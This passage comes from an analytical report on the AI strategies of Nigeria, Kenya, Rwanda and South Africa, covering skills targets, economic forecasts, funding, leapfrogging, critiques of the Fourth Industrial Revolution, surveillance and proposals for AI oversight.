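The ministry also cited a working-age share of 75% for Nigeria. That cannot be right if 42% of Nigerians are under 15, so the estimate leaves it out. Some of the 66 million are students or are not looking for work, so it is unclear how many count as "workforce". The table gives three possibilities.

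| Share of the age group in the workforce | Young workforce | 70% of it | People to train each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66 million | 46.2 million | 9.2 million |
| Three-quarters | 49.5 million | 34.7 million | 6.9 million |
| Half | 33 million | 23.1 million | 4.6 million |

The government's main training scheme, the Three Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT), aims to teach technology skills to three million Nigerians in four years. That is 750,000 a year, or about a ninth of the middle estimate. Its courses cover technology in general, but even if every course counted as AI training and 3MTT met its target, it would reach less than a tenth of the people in the middle row.

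Training would also have to continue after five years because, on the assumptions above, about four million Nigerians turn 16 each year. If three-quarters of them join the workforce, the country would have to train 2.1 million newcomers a year to stay at 70%, nearly three times 3MTT's planned rate. Teachers would be a constraint too. An instructor who taught four classes of 100 people a year would reach 400, so the middle estimate would require about 17,000 instructors. The ministry reported that many institutions lack trained educators, and it cited the president of the Nigeria Computer Society, who said that only 3% of the country's IT professionals focus on AI and robotics.

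All this depends on what counts as a skill. A one-hour phone or radio lesson on using a chatbot could plausibly reach tens of millions of people, but a course that prepares someone for a technical job could not, at least within five years. The ministry's link to unemployment implies something closer to the technical course.

The unemployment target is also vague, because the effect of a five-point cut depends on the starting rate. It would be a solid improvement on a rate of 30% but would eliminate unemployment if the rate were 5%. The planned cut is also small compared with the training target. If both targets refer to the same young workforce, Nigeria would train 70 of every 100 people to move five into work, or 14 for each person who gained a job. Most of the others would presumably have jobs already, and training might help them do those jobs better, but the ministry did not make that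 case.

Training people does not create jobs for them either. The ministry cited a forecast by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, that 28 million Nigerian jobs will require digital skills by 2030. Under the middle estimate, more people under 36 would have AI skills than there would be jobs requiring digital skills of any kind. A target of one or two million, though much less impressive, would be much more useful if it came with a definition of the skill and a count of who found work.

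### Where the trillions come from

The Nigerian and Kenyan ministries both cite PwC's estimate that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The estimate comes from PwC's 2017 study *Sizing the Prize*, published five years before ChatGPT was released. The Nigerian ministry also repeats PwC's remark that this is more than the current output of China and India combined. That was true in 2017, but by 2024 China's economy alone was larger than $15.7 trillion.

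PwC expected the gains to be very uneven. It forecast that AI would raise GDP by about 26% in China and 14.5% in North America, and that these two would receive roughly two-thirds of the global gain. It forecast 5.6%, or $1.2 trillion, for Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets grouped together, and 5.4% for Latin America. It expected developing countries to gain less because they would adopt AI more slowly.

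Nigeria's ministry reported that caveat fairly, then called it "intriguing" how much value was "up for grabs". It also mentioned a boost of up to 26% for "local economies" without saying that the figure was for China.

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* states that AI will generate $1.2 trillion in Africa by 2030 and add 5.6% to the continent's GDP. It names no source, but both numbers match PwC's for a group that also includes Australia and much of Asia. They cannot both be right for Africa alone, because $1.2 trillion is 5.6% of about $21 trillion, and Africa's economy is nearer $3 trillion. Applying 5.6% to Africa's actual GDP gives about $170 billion, which is within the African Union's estimate of $110 billion to $220 billion a year from generative AI but only about a seventh of the strategy's figure.

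Nigeria's strategy also presented McKinsey's forecast more favourably than McKinsey had. The ministry cited the estimate of $13 trillion by 2030 and added that developing countries had a "great opportunity to capture as much as 15 percent". In its 2018 modelling, McKinsey had put the gain for developing countries at 5% to 15%, compared with 20% to 25% for the leading countries. The ministry quoted only the top of the lower range and left out the leading countries' larger gain.

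The $19.9 trillion in South Africa's withdrawn draft matches a 2024 forecast by IDC, a market research company. IDC added up the effects of several years, whereas PwC estimated how much larger the economy would be in 2030, so the higher figure does not mean expectations had risen.

Forecasts for single countries deserve at least as much caution. Rwanda's government predicted an AI ecosystem worth $589 million by 2028, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda Seeks U.S.$76 Million for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). Nigeria's ministry expected a national AI market of $434.4 million in 2026, growing by 44.2% a year, which would make it about $900 million in 2028. Together, the forecasts imply that Rwanda's AI sector will be almost two-thirds the size of Nigeria's, although Nigeria has roughly fifteen times as many people. The two governments may have been measuring different things.

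PwC expected smaller gains in poor countries because fewer people and companies there would use AI, so these numbers support spending on adoption. They give little support to the idea that Africa stands to gain trillions. They also predate recent AI or only partly reflect it, so the true gains could be larger or smaller, and the numbers are unsuitable as a budget forecast.

### Google's advice to "AI Sprinters"

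Google's *AI Sprinters* report, which Nigeria's ministry endorsed, begins with cloud-first policies. Its other three recommendations are national programmes for AI skills, modern national data systems and regulation that enables AI.

Google's list resembles the priorities in the table of goals, with infrastructure and skills first and regulation last. It presents regulation as a way to help AI spread, and its four items don't include a body that could inspect or stop a system. Nigeria's ministry went well beyond this by proposing an independent regulator.

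Google's advice to rent computing power may still be reasonable, even though Google sells cloud computing. A start-up can rent a powerful computer for a week instead of buying one, and a ministry doesn't have to keep a data centre running through power cuts. Rwanda's government had planned its own cloud-first strategy in 2023, and it measures progress by the change in the cost of cloud computing in Rwandan francs.

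The currency matters because foreign providers generally set their prices in dollars. Nigeria's ministry reported that the naira had lost more than 70% of its value against the dollar in a year. A Lagos company renting computing from abroad would have seen its naira bill rise steeply even if its usage stayed the same. If it owned the machines, it would still have to pay for imported chips, but only occasionally. Kenya's ministry also describes reliance on foreign data centres as a risk to privacy and national security.

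### Money and delivery

Kenya has the most expensive plan. Kabogo put its cost at 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) when he launched it, or 30 billion shillings a year for five years (Owili and Aoko, *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan*). *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* (Kimani, 2025) called the sum a budget, but it is better understood as an estimate of need. The Standard described the cost as a financing challenge that the government "has yet to fully resolve". The strategy's project tables have columns for outcomes and indicators but none for costs, so a reader cannot see what the 152 billion shillings would buy.

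At least one of the ministry's stated aims, to produce AI-specific chips in Kenya within five years, looks impossible at that price. A factory for advanced AI chips typically costs more than $10 billion, many times the estimate for the whole strategy. Kenya could assemble devices or make simpler chips for far less, and it plans to open more assembly centres, but this would fall short of the ministry's aim.

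Foreign money will not easily fill the gap. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects across Africa, less than Kenya alone says it needs. Michael Michie, who runs the Kenyan company EverseTech and sat on the strategy's working group, told The Standard that such money could give start-ups and researchers affordable access to serious computing power. He also wanted Kenya to insist on local skills and infrastructure, local control where necessary, and benefits for the wider economy, because he thought the country would otherwise adopt AI without building an industry.

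Kenya's ministry has since drafted a 2025–2030 roadmap for implementing the strategy. In it, the ministry promises better public services and new tools for farmers and clinics, and identifies power generation, skills, data and trust as the keys to success. *Real test lies ahead for Kenya's new AI roadmap*, an opinion piece in Nation, raised doubts about delivery in its headline. Before the strategy was finished, Kenyan officials and innovators had also told its drafters that politics, more than strategic need, might decide which sectors received money.

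Rwanda's plan would cost $76.5 million over five years, according to The New Times. Kenya's estimate is about fifteen times as high, for a population about four times as large. Rwanda has a better chance of finding the money because its plan costs less and names an institution for each task.

Some funding for Rwanda's 2023 plan has arrived, mainly from a donor. In October 2025 Yves Iradukunda, a minister of state for ICT, told senators that funding for the AI Scaling Hub had risen from the Gates Foundation's first $7.5 million to 25 billion francs (roughly $17 million), according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). He expected the first applications to be in use in 2026 and said that part of the money would go to local start-ups. This is progress, but the money pays for the hub's own programme, and much of the plan still needs other funding.

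In June 2026, Rwanda's Cabinet approved a national agency to accelerate AI "development, innovation, adoption, investment and governance", according to KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026). Two months earlier, UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) had warned that scarce talent, scattered data and a lack of finance could hold the country back. It recommended a coordinated strategy for talent, data, innovation, regulation and inclusion. The 2023 policy had already covered most of these areas, which suggests that Rwanda has more difficulty carrying out its plans than choosing them.

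Nigeria is harder to assess because the August 2024 draft has no budget. The ministry rated the likelihood of a funding shortfall as only medium, which seems optimistic given its own figures. Nigeria spends about 0.2% of GDP on research and development, compared with a world average of 2.2%. Based on the ministry's figure for the size of the economy, that is less than $1 billion a year for all research. The state had at least begun to fund some AI work, with grants to 45 start-ups and researchers.

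The ministry also listed Nigeria's "track record" in carrying out strategies and projects among the limitations on AI in the country. That admission makes the draft's lack of an implementation plan harder to excuse.

South Africa has no AI policy in force, so its spending cannot be measured against one. In 2020 the commission recognised that the state was "fiscally constrained" and looked for ways to redirect existing money. It wanted departments to use their purchasing power to create a first market for new industries. A hospital's order for equipment, for instance, might also launch a local manufacturer. The commission also accepted that focusing on clear industrial priorities might mean running fewer programmes, a possibility that neither the Nigerian nor the Kenyan ministry mentioned to its readers.

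## Is the revolution real, and can African countries leapfrog into it?

People often confuse the claim that historians should count the Fourth Industrial Revolution as a new industrial revolution with the claim that AI is changing economies quickly. By late 2026, the evidence roughly supported the second claim but gave reason to doubt the first. African governments also face the more practical question of whether a country with patchy electricity and broadband can skip ahead to AI as many countries skipped landlines. Mobile money is the usual evidence that it can, but mobile money succeeded in Kenya and failed in South Africa, and most uses of AI need more than it did.

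### The case for leapfrogging

Advocates of leapfrogging cite mobile phones as evidence. In Sauti Tech's *Leaping ahead*, President Cyril Ramaphosa points to their rapid spread to argue that 4IR technologies let developing economies leapfrog the technologies of earlier industrial revolutions. Mobile money, which lets people hold and send money by phone without a bank account, is an even better example. According to Brookings' *Capturing the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), Africa had nearly half of the world's mobile money accounts in 2018.

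The economic argument behind these examples is that a country without copper telephone lines and bank branches can go straight to a cheaper system. It has no companies, workers or regulators that depend on the older one and might resist a replacement. The African Union had this in mind in 2020 when it counted the continent's lack of older systems as an advantage. ISS African Futures' *Leapfrogging* applies the same reasoning to electricity, recommending mini-grids (small local power networks) for rural people who have no supply.

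Some advocates expected much more than payments. The World Economic Forum (2016) pointed to four young Ugandans who had invented a smartphone sensor to diagnose malaria without a blood sample, and to South African surgeons who had fitted a 3D-printed jaw implant, the second such operation in the world. These examples show that Africans can innovate with advanced technology, but not that a health service can supply it to millions of patients, which leapfrogging would require.

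Tshilidzi Marwala, the deputy chair of South Africa's 4IR commission, argued that investment in connected devices would let Africa "leapfrog to the new era of prosperity" (Marwala, 2020). He thought African countries could take part in the business even if they made none of the devices, because specialists in Ghana, Rwanda, South Africa and Kenya could analyse the data. In the same article, he quoted Schwab's open question of whether the revolution would help African countries leapfrog or "only exacerbate existing development inequalities".

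There is also a political argument for the phrase. Broadband, schools, clinics and farms belong to different ministries, and none of them has much reason to pay for what another needs. A president who gives the programme one name can bring those ministries together and defend a single budget. The sums are large enough to need that backing. The African Union wanted $20 billion of additional digital investment between 2020 and 2025, rising to $50 billion a year from 2026. This is a reasonable argument for having a slogan, although a different one might have worked as well.

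In *The gains of 4IR in Africa*, Marwala (2022) acknowledged that Africa had not yet made the leap. He wrote that the continent was "certainly not on par" with the rest of the world, had far too few AI experts and made none of the computers or smartphones it used. He also described giving up to 15 computers to his old primary school. When he returned a few months later, they were still in their boxes because the people there had never used a computer, and he wrote that he had "missed the point completely."

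### What mobile money needed

Kenya's M-Pesa, the best-known mobile money service, required little of its users. The mobile operator Safaricom launched it in 2007, using text-message menus that worked on the cheapest phones. Customers needed a phone signal, an identity document and someone nearby who would exchange cash for an electronic balance. Safaricom eventually recruited tens of thousands of shopkeepers to do that.

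Other conditions were less obvious. Many Kenyans worked in cities and sent money to relatives in villages, often by handing it to a bus driver, so the service solved a problem people already had. Safaricom had most of the country's mobile customers, so the recipient was usually on the same network. The central bank allowed the service to start without a banking licence and wrote detailed rules later.

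Mobile money did badly where these conditions were missing. Vodacom launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010, hoping for ten million users, and closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active users. Most South African adults already had bank accounts. In Nigeria, the central bank kept phone companies from running mobile money themselves for years, and the two largest operators began offering it through their own licensed subsidiaries only in 2022. But in Rwanda, mobile money spread widely after MTN introduced it in 2010.

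South Africa's failure partly supports the advocates, since the country with the most developed banks had the least to gain from skipping them. Nigeria's delay is harder to fit into the theory, because many Nigerians had no bank account but a regulatory decision held the technology back. Kenyans skipped landlines and bank branches, but only after companies had built a mobile network and millions of people had bought phones.

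### What AI needs

In 2024, the African Union said AI requires reliable electricity, broadband, data centres, computing power, large sets of good data, and people with the right skills. How much of this a country needs depends on whether it wants to use AI or build it.

| | Mobile money | Using a foreign AI model | Building and running AI at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Basic phone | Usually a smartphone or computer | Servers with specialised chips |
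| Electricity | Enough to charge phones and run masts | Much the same, as the data centre is abroad | A large supply without interruptions |
| Connection | Text-message signal | Usually the internet | High-capacity fibre |
| Data | A customer's identity and balance | Local-language data, for good answers | Large local datasets |
| Skills | Agents who can handle cash and records | Users who can spot a wrong answer | Engineers and researchers |

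Leapfrogging looks most plausible in the middle column. A nurse in rural Rwanda can ask an AI model about a drug dose without waiting for a national data centre. The price of a given level of AI capability has also fallen very quickly, which favours countries that buy late. But the nurse has to notice when the answer is wrong, and models still tend to perform worse in many African languages than in English.

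The gaps in electricity and internet access are large even for ordinary use. Turobov (2025) wrote that nearly 600 million people in Africa lacked electricity and that fibre connections had yet to reach 300 million. World Bank figures for 2023 show that about 88% of South Africans and 76% of Kenyans had access to electricity, compared with a little over 60% of Nigerians and Rwandans. Roughly three-quarters of South Africans used the internet, but fewer than half of people in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda did. The electricity figures overstate how many people have reliable power, because they include households whose supply often fails. South Africa, for example, had scheduled power cuts on most days of 2023.

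The figures are more discouraging for African countries that want to build their own AI. The largest data centres American companies are now building draw a gigawatt or more. Kenya's peak electricity demand is about 2.4 gigawatts, so one such site would take roughly two-fifths of it. A smaller data centre could still serve Kenyan hospitals and companies well, but it could not train models that compete with the leading ones.

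In *Big Brother*, Tunde Okunoye (2021) concluded from gaps like these that the older infrastructure has to come first, because AI depends on technologies of the second and third industrial revolutions, such as power grids, transport and broadband. He argued that countries which neglect them "will falter". His example was the use of AI to track disease in Johannesburg during the COVID-19 pandemic. He considered it the most visible public-private use of AI for social good at the time, and he was not surprised that it happened in the continent's most advanced economy.

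The advocates' best reply is that new technology can replace some old infrastructure. Mini-grids can bring electricity to a village far from the national grid, and satellite internet now reaches customers in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Marwala gave the example of drones that deliver blood to rural areas of Rwanda. But a drone can replace a road only when the cargo is light and urgent. A farmer who gets good advice from an AI model still needs fertiliser and a lorry to take the harvest to market.

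The evidence therefore supports a limited kind of leapfrogging. People can skip a stage when a new technology does the same job with fewer resources. AI services delivered by phone sometimes do this, but a national AI industry does not, because it needs more electricity, data and specialists than the industries it is supposed to leap over.

### Is there a fourth revolution?

Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, denies that the revolution exists. In *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021), he derives five conditions for an industrial revolution from the first one: a revolution in technology, a transformation of how people work, a fundamental change in workplace relations, new forms of community and social life, and a transformation of the world economy. He finds that the second and third revolutions meet these conditions and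 that the supposed fourth does not.

He examined the technological condition most closely. Moll (2023), in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, surveyed more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles to find out which technologies people associate with the 4IR. He then traced the most popular ones back to their origins:

- AI and machine learning began in the 1950s.
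- The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961.
- The internet of things goes back at least to the early 1980s, when staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine to check from their desks whether it had cold drinks.
- Two researchers described the conditions for a blockchain in 1991, long before Bitcoin.

Schwab could answer that the combination is new, because he defined the revolution by the fusion of technologies. Moll has two replies, the first taken from Jeremy Rifkin, a writer on the third industrial revolution. Rifkin argued that digital technology has always worked by turning sounds, images and physical processes into information that networks can recombine. On this view, computers have been fusing technologies for decades. Moll's second reply is that earlier revolutions also combined technologies, as when British mills joined the steam engine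 to spinning and weaving machines.

The argument from origins is weaker than it looks, because what matters is when a technology begins to change how people live and work. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines decades before 1760, when Schwab's first revolution starts, but people don't conclude from this that there was no first revolution. Moll's own figures show the number of factory robots rising from about 750,000 around 2000 to more than three million by 2022, a large change even if the basic design is old.

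His five conditions are a better test because most of them concern effects. By that test, declaring a 4IR was at best premature. According to an essay in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, Friedrich Engels wrote of an "industrial revolution" in the 1840s, and the phrase entered English only in 1882, long after the event. Schwab announced the fourth while it was supposedly still beginning. Historians may one day decide he was right, but nobody can know that yet, so a government writing an AI strategy can't rely on it.

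### The revolution as an ideology

If the revolution is not happening, the success of the phrase needs another explanation. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology* (2022), Moll assumes that the global free-market order was in trouble after the 2008 financial crisis, and says that the people who gain most from that order needed a hopeful account of its future. He argues that talk of the 4IR gave them one, in which new technology would bring jobs and prosperity. He concludes that this talk leads people to see social change as the product of technology when it depends on political choices.

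Moll also describes how to produce the message. A speaker lists between seven and fifteen impressive technologies, says they are converging as never before, predicts that they will transform everything, and presents them as successors to steam and electricity. Ministerial speeches about the 4IR often follow this pattern.

His most concrete evidence concerns a 2018 World Economic Forum forecast that changes in the division of work between people and machines would remove 75 million jobs and create 133 million. Moll found that the researchers had asked senior managers about the future of their own companies, then generalised from the answers. He acknowledges that Schwab had been much more cautious about employment in 2016. He also quotes Marwala's 2018 warning that those who failed to master the revolution would be "thrown into the dustbin of backwardness".

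This is good evidence that the Forum's optimism went beyond its data. It is weaker evidence that the 4IR serves an elite, because a story can suit powerful people and still be true, and ministers can repeat it for their own reasons. Showing that the story is false requires a separate historical argument. Moll provides one, so his explanation of the phrase's success is best read as a supplement to it.

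### AI can change economies either way

Moll accepts that technology is advancing, but he objects to calling this a fourth industrial revolution. In 2022 he accepted that information technology was accelerating, and in an interview with the Indian magazine Down To Earth he allowed that new technologies can disrupt existing economic processes.

In 2023, however, he argued that rapid progress in AI did not justify talk of an AI revolution. That judgement has held up poorly. The journal accepted his article in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that self-driving vehicles were not ready for public roads, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

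AI systems have improved a great deal even since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that on its hardest checkable tasks, public models could succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so they do not show how well a model would run a clinic.

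Some of the economic effects are already visible in work that African governments had hoped to attract. In 2020 the African Union cited outsourced office services and mobile money as evidence that digitalisation creates jobs. Call centres are a large part of the outsourcing industry. After more than a decade of growth, call centre employment worldwide peaked in December 2023, and the data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that it had fallen 5.3% since then. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

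AI is quickly changing some occupations and a great deal of investment, but its effect on total economic output has so far been modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

None of this settles whether a fourth industrial revolution is under way. Someone who agrees with Moll could attribute all of it to the third, in which computers keep taking on more kinds of work. Either way, a call-centre worker in Nairobi who loses a job to a chatbot is harmed just as much. The employment ministry needs to know which jobs are at risk and how soon, and it can find that out without settling the historical question.

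### Who gains?

Trevor Ngwane, a sociologist at the University of Johannesburg, which Marwala led at the time, is more concerned with who benefits from the revolution than with whether it is real. He accepts that new technology can reduce drudgery and leave workers more time for other things, but objects that a global capitalist class monopolises the gains, as The Conversation reported in 2022. The article's example is digital labour platforms, which raise money mostly from investors in rich countries and enter poorer ones without buying assets, hiring employees or contributing to public funds.

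Ngwane thinks the language of revolution protects this arrangement. He argued that people find it hard to challenge a change that seems to follow "the laws of nature, of history, of technology". The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola similarly said that the idea appeals because "it's apolitical" and lets people discuss progress without discussing power. The publisher's summary of Ngwane and Tshoaedi's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A Sociological Critique* (2021) applies the argument to governments. Countries hear that they must adopt the technologies "come what may", without first working out how these would affect their economy and each class within it.

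Other critics focus on the companies. Okunoye observed that private firms, from Google and Facebook to small start-ups, ran the most promising AI projects in Africa, whereas in Britain the public health service was using AI to fight disease. Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024), in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, argue that large technology companies use charitable AI projects to promote technical solutions to social problems, and so create new ways to collect rents. They regard the AI for social good movement as closely related to the 4IR.

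Marwala proposed entrepreneurship in response to the worry about ordinary workers. He wanted street hawkers to use technology to reach new markets and perhaps to franchise their businesses. That could help some traders, though it is unclear how much of the extra income the platform would take. Entrepreneurship also offers little to people who depend on a wage. Ugar, in *Reimagining the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Africa*, cites South Africa's Standard Bank, which cut almost 1,200 jobs and closed 91 branches as it moved its services online.

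M-Pesa is better evidence against the more pessimistic critics. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households, 2% of the total, out of poverty. Its owners also made a lot of money, so poor people can evidently gain from a technology that a large company controls. Ngwane's question therefore needs a separate answer for each service, which will depend on prices, taxes and labour law.

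### Techno-colonialism and surveillance

Edmund Terem Ugar, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, raises a different concern. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution, Techno-Colonialism, and the Sub-Saharan Africa Response*, he defines techno-colonialism as the transfer of a technology, together with "its values and norms", from one place to another. He argues that technologies carry the values and worldviews of their designers, and that sub-Saharan Africa has a history of outsiders imposing both. He concludes that Africans should be cautious about 4IR technologies, but he still considers them relevant to the region's development.

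He advises African governments to be cautious, favouring economically useful technologies and rejecting those that conflict with African values, such as sex robots and lethal autonomous weapons. He also thinks they should draw on indigenous knowledge to develop their own technologies. *Reimagining the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Africa* criticises the governments more harshly. It describes their approach as "cut-and-paste" and accuses leaders of using the 4IR as a catchphrase to score political points while schools and electricity supplies remain inadequate.

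In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Recolonisation of Africa* (2021), Ernesto Benyera argues that the looting of Africa began with people, moved on to natural resources and now continues with data. He worries mainly about the wealth that companies take out of Africa, whereas Ugar's main concern is the values that technology brings in. A government could deal with Benyera's problem by taxing foreign companies or requiring them to share data, but neither measure would change the assumptions built into their products.

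Ugar's definition is very broad. It would cover a Kenyan payment system in Rwanda as well as an American chatbot in Nigeria. It also does not mention force, which was central to colonial rule. Users can also change what a technology is for. The British company Vodafone developed M-Pesa with British aid money and first tested it as a way to repay small loans, but Kenyans in the trial began sending money to one another, and that became its main purpose. AI may be harder to adapt, because users cannot easily see the designers' choices contained in its training data.

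In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Inclusiveness, Affordability, Cultural Identity, and Ethical Orientation*, Reginald Oduor, a philosopher at the University of Nairobi, rejects the assumption that people can only adjust to technological change. He proposes the four principles in his title as a guide for African countries. A ministry could apply the first two fairly directly, for instance by refusing to buy a service that works only on expensive phones.

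The colonial comparison fits surveillance least well, because African governments buy the equipment themselves. Chinese companies and banks supply or finance much of the AI surveillance equipment on the continent, and Israeli firms supply most of the rest, according to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). Governments usually justify the purchases as a way to fight crime. Researchers from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, examined installations in several cities and found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime. They also found that cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and where protests have taken place.

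The suppliers profit from these systems, but the choice of neighbourhood seems to reflect what the governments buying them want. A camera designed in Lagos or Nairobi could do the same harm.

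## What do the strategies say about safety, oversight and frontier AI?

All the strategies endorse ethical principles, but they offer much less on oversight and very little on frontier AI. South Africa's 2026 draft policy, which the minister withdrew about two weeks after publication, proposed the strongest oversight and would have created a regulator to audit AI systems. Nigeria's 2024 draft went furthest in naming severe risks, listing existential risks, an AI arms race and goal alignment among its risk factors, but its table of remedies covers none of them.

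By July 2026 none of the four countries had passed a comprehensive AI law, though bills in Nigeria and Kenya would create regulators. Researchers disagree about whether the strategies' limited treatment of frontier AI is a failing or a sensible choice for countries with no frontier developers.

### How the documents compare

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients see a doctor first. An ethical principle commits the hospital to treating patients fairly. A regulator can demand the records and have the system switched off. A testing rule requires someone to look for dangerous mistakes before the system is used, and an incident-reporting rule lets other hospitals learn about mistakes that happen later. Even with all of these safeguards, the hospital could be unprepared for a criminal who uses a powerful foreign model to break into its network.

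The table compares the documents on each of these points.

| Document | Ethical principles | Body with powers over AI | Safety testing or incident reporting | Severe risks from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2026 draft (withdrawn) | Six, from "Fairness" to "Accountability" | A regulator to "perform audits, and issue certifications" | Mandatory bias tests for high-stakes systems, but no duty to report incidents | "unpredictable risks" from some highly capable models |
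| Rwanda, 2023 (published summary) | Guidelines by the utilities regulator | A new office for "coordinating stakeholders" | A "controlled testing environment", but no incident reporting | Not mentioned |
| Nigeria, 2024 draft | Suggestions include "decoloniality" and "technical robustness and safety" | An "independent body" to review uses of AI | A planned framework for "safety and security risks" | "Existential Risks", "AI Arms Race" and "Goal alignment risk" |
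| Kenya, 2025 | "ethical oversight" and inclusion | Governance that includes "oversight mechanisms" | "frameworks that safeguard against such threats" | Misuse, including "automated cyberattacks" |
| African Union, 2024 | Principles for member states to "domesticate" | Left to member states | Touches on AI safety | Touches on frontier risk |

The African Union's strategy gives far more space to bias and surveillance than to frontier AI.

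### South Africa's proposed regulators

The 2026 draft was a large change from the commission's work in 2020, when even the legal workstream had no explicit brief to regulate technology. In it, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed seven new bodies.

| Proposed body | Main task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
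| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge decisions made by AI and obtain redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety and publish guidelines |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track the efficiency of public services |

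The news site TechCentral considered this "bureaucratic ambition" the draft's most striking feature. The criticism is fair, because the department had not worked out how the bodies would fit together. It made both the ethics board and the regulator responsible for fairness, and called the regulator an "Authority" in one section and a "Council" in the next. Existing regulators for telecoms, privacy, competition and finance would have kept their own areas, and another forum would have coordinated them. The department suggested that the commission could house some of the new bodies, which might have reduced the cost.

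It planned to start designing the institutions and looking for money only in the second year. It modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, a state scheme for road accident victims that has a long history of deficits.

The regulator's main powers would have been to audit and certify systems. The department did not say whether the regulator could fine a company or order it to switch a system off. It listed licensing for high-risk systems only as an option, although licensing would have given the regulator much more power by letting it refuse permission before anyone was harmed. The safety institute would have done research and given advice, with no power over companies.

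Most of the testing in the draft concerns bias. The draft would have required bias tests and periodic independent certification for high-stakes systems, and given the public access to the audits. The department also suggested security audits and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These safeguards are useful, but a system that treats every group equally can still give dangerous advice.

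The draft does not require anyone to report AI incidents. The closest provision is a plan for mandatory reporting on the AI systems that public bodies deploy, which would show where the state uses AI but not necessarily where those systems have failed. If a triage system in a Durban hospital wrongly gave heart patients low priority, a Cape Town hospital using the same system might not find out until the next audit.

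The department was firmer on human control. It wanted critical systems to have "built-in safety brakes" and to stay under human control at all times. But it mistakenly counted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a form of this control. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Most of this happens before the model reaches its users. RLHF can make a model more helpful and less likely to cause harm, but it does not let a nurse or a civil servant overrule a particular decision.

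The draft's six ethical principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft uses the same six, in the same order, for its AI products. The company's South African arm had commented on the 2024 framework, but the department gives no source for the list. The match probably did little harm, because most governments would accept all six principles, but it shows that such a list reveals little about a country's own priorities.

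The draft deals with frontier AI only briefly, mainly in its section on research and innovation. There the department wrote that "highly capable AI foundation models" would need further policy, because some of them present "unpredictable risks". It proposed different regulatory thresholds for such models, meaning levels of capability or computing power above which stricter rules apply. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The South African department did not suggest a number, describe the risks or assign the proposed safety institute to study them.

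The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the draft had been welcomed as a milestone towards formal regulation. The redraft could keep the regulator and the reference to capable models, or drop both.

### Nigeria's existential risks

Nigeria's case contradicts any simple claim that African strategies ignore severe AI risk. NCAIR, the state's AI centre, hosts the published strategy, and the August 2024 draft of that strategy has a whole chapter on risk. In it the communications ministry lists 25 risk factors, from job losses to statistical validity. Three of them are central to debates about frontier AI:

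- *Existential risks* usually means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.
- An *AI arms race* is a contest in which countries or companies may neglect safety to get ahead of one another.
- *Goal alignment* is the problem of making a system pursue what people actually want. A system that fails at this may work very competently towards the wrong goal.

These are the usual meanings in the field. The ministry does not define the terms in the chapter, so its drafters may have meant something looser.

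The ministry also plotted the risk factors on a matrix of probability and impact, which can help a government decide what to deal with first. This matrix gives a reader little to act on, because the ministry does not explain how the risks were scored and gives the source only as "Compiled by authors". The matrix also mixes very different kinds of problem, including existential risk and a company's inability to measure the return on its AI investment.

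The mixture probably comes from the ministry's business sources. The ministry cites PwC for dividing national risks into economic, ethical and societal ones, with "goal misalignment" as an example of an ethical risk. It also draws on a KPMG survey of executives, a McKinsey list of unintended consequences and a World Economic Forum survey of chief risk officers. None of these is an obvious guide to what a Nigerian ministry should worry about, although the Forum's respondents warned that AI could cause substantial harm.

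The ministry took its method of managing risk from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Under the framework, an organisation assigns responsibility for risk, identifies the risks in each use of AI, measures them and then acts on them. In its chapter on risk, the ministry reported that NIST lists six characteristics of a trustworthy system, but NIST lists seven. The ministry left out "safe", which means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The omission was probably a mistake.

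Halfway through the chapter, the ministry moves from the risks of AI to the risks of "implementing the National AI Strategy". Its table of mitigations covers only the implementation risks.

| Obstacle | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Example of a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little funding | Medium | High | High | Public-private partnerships |
| Too few skilled workers | Medium | High | High | AI degrees at universities |
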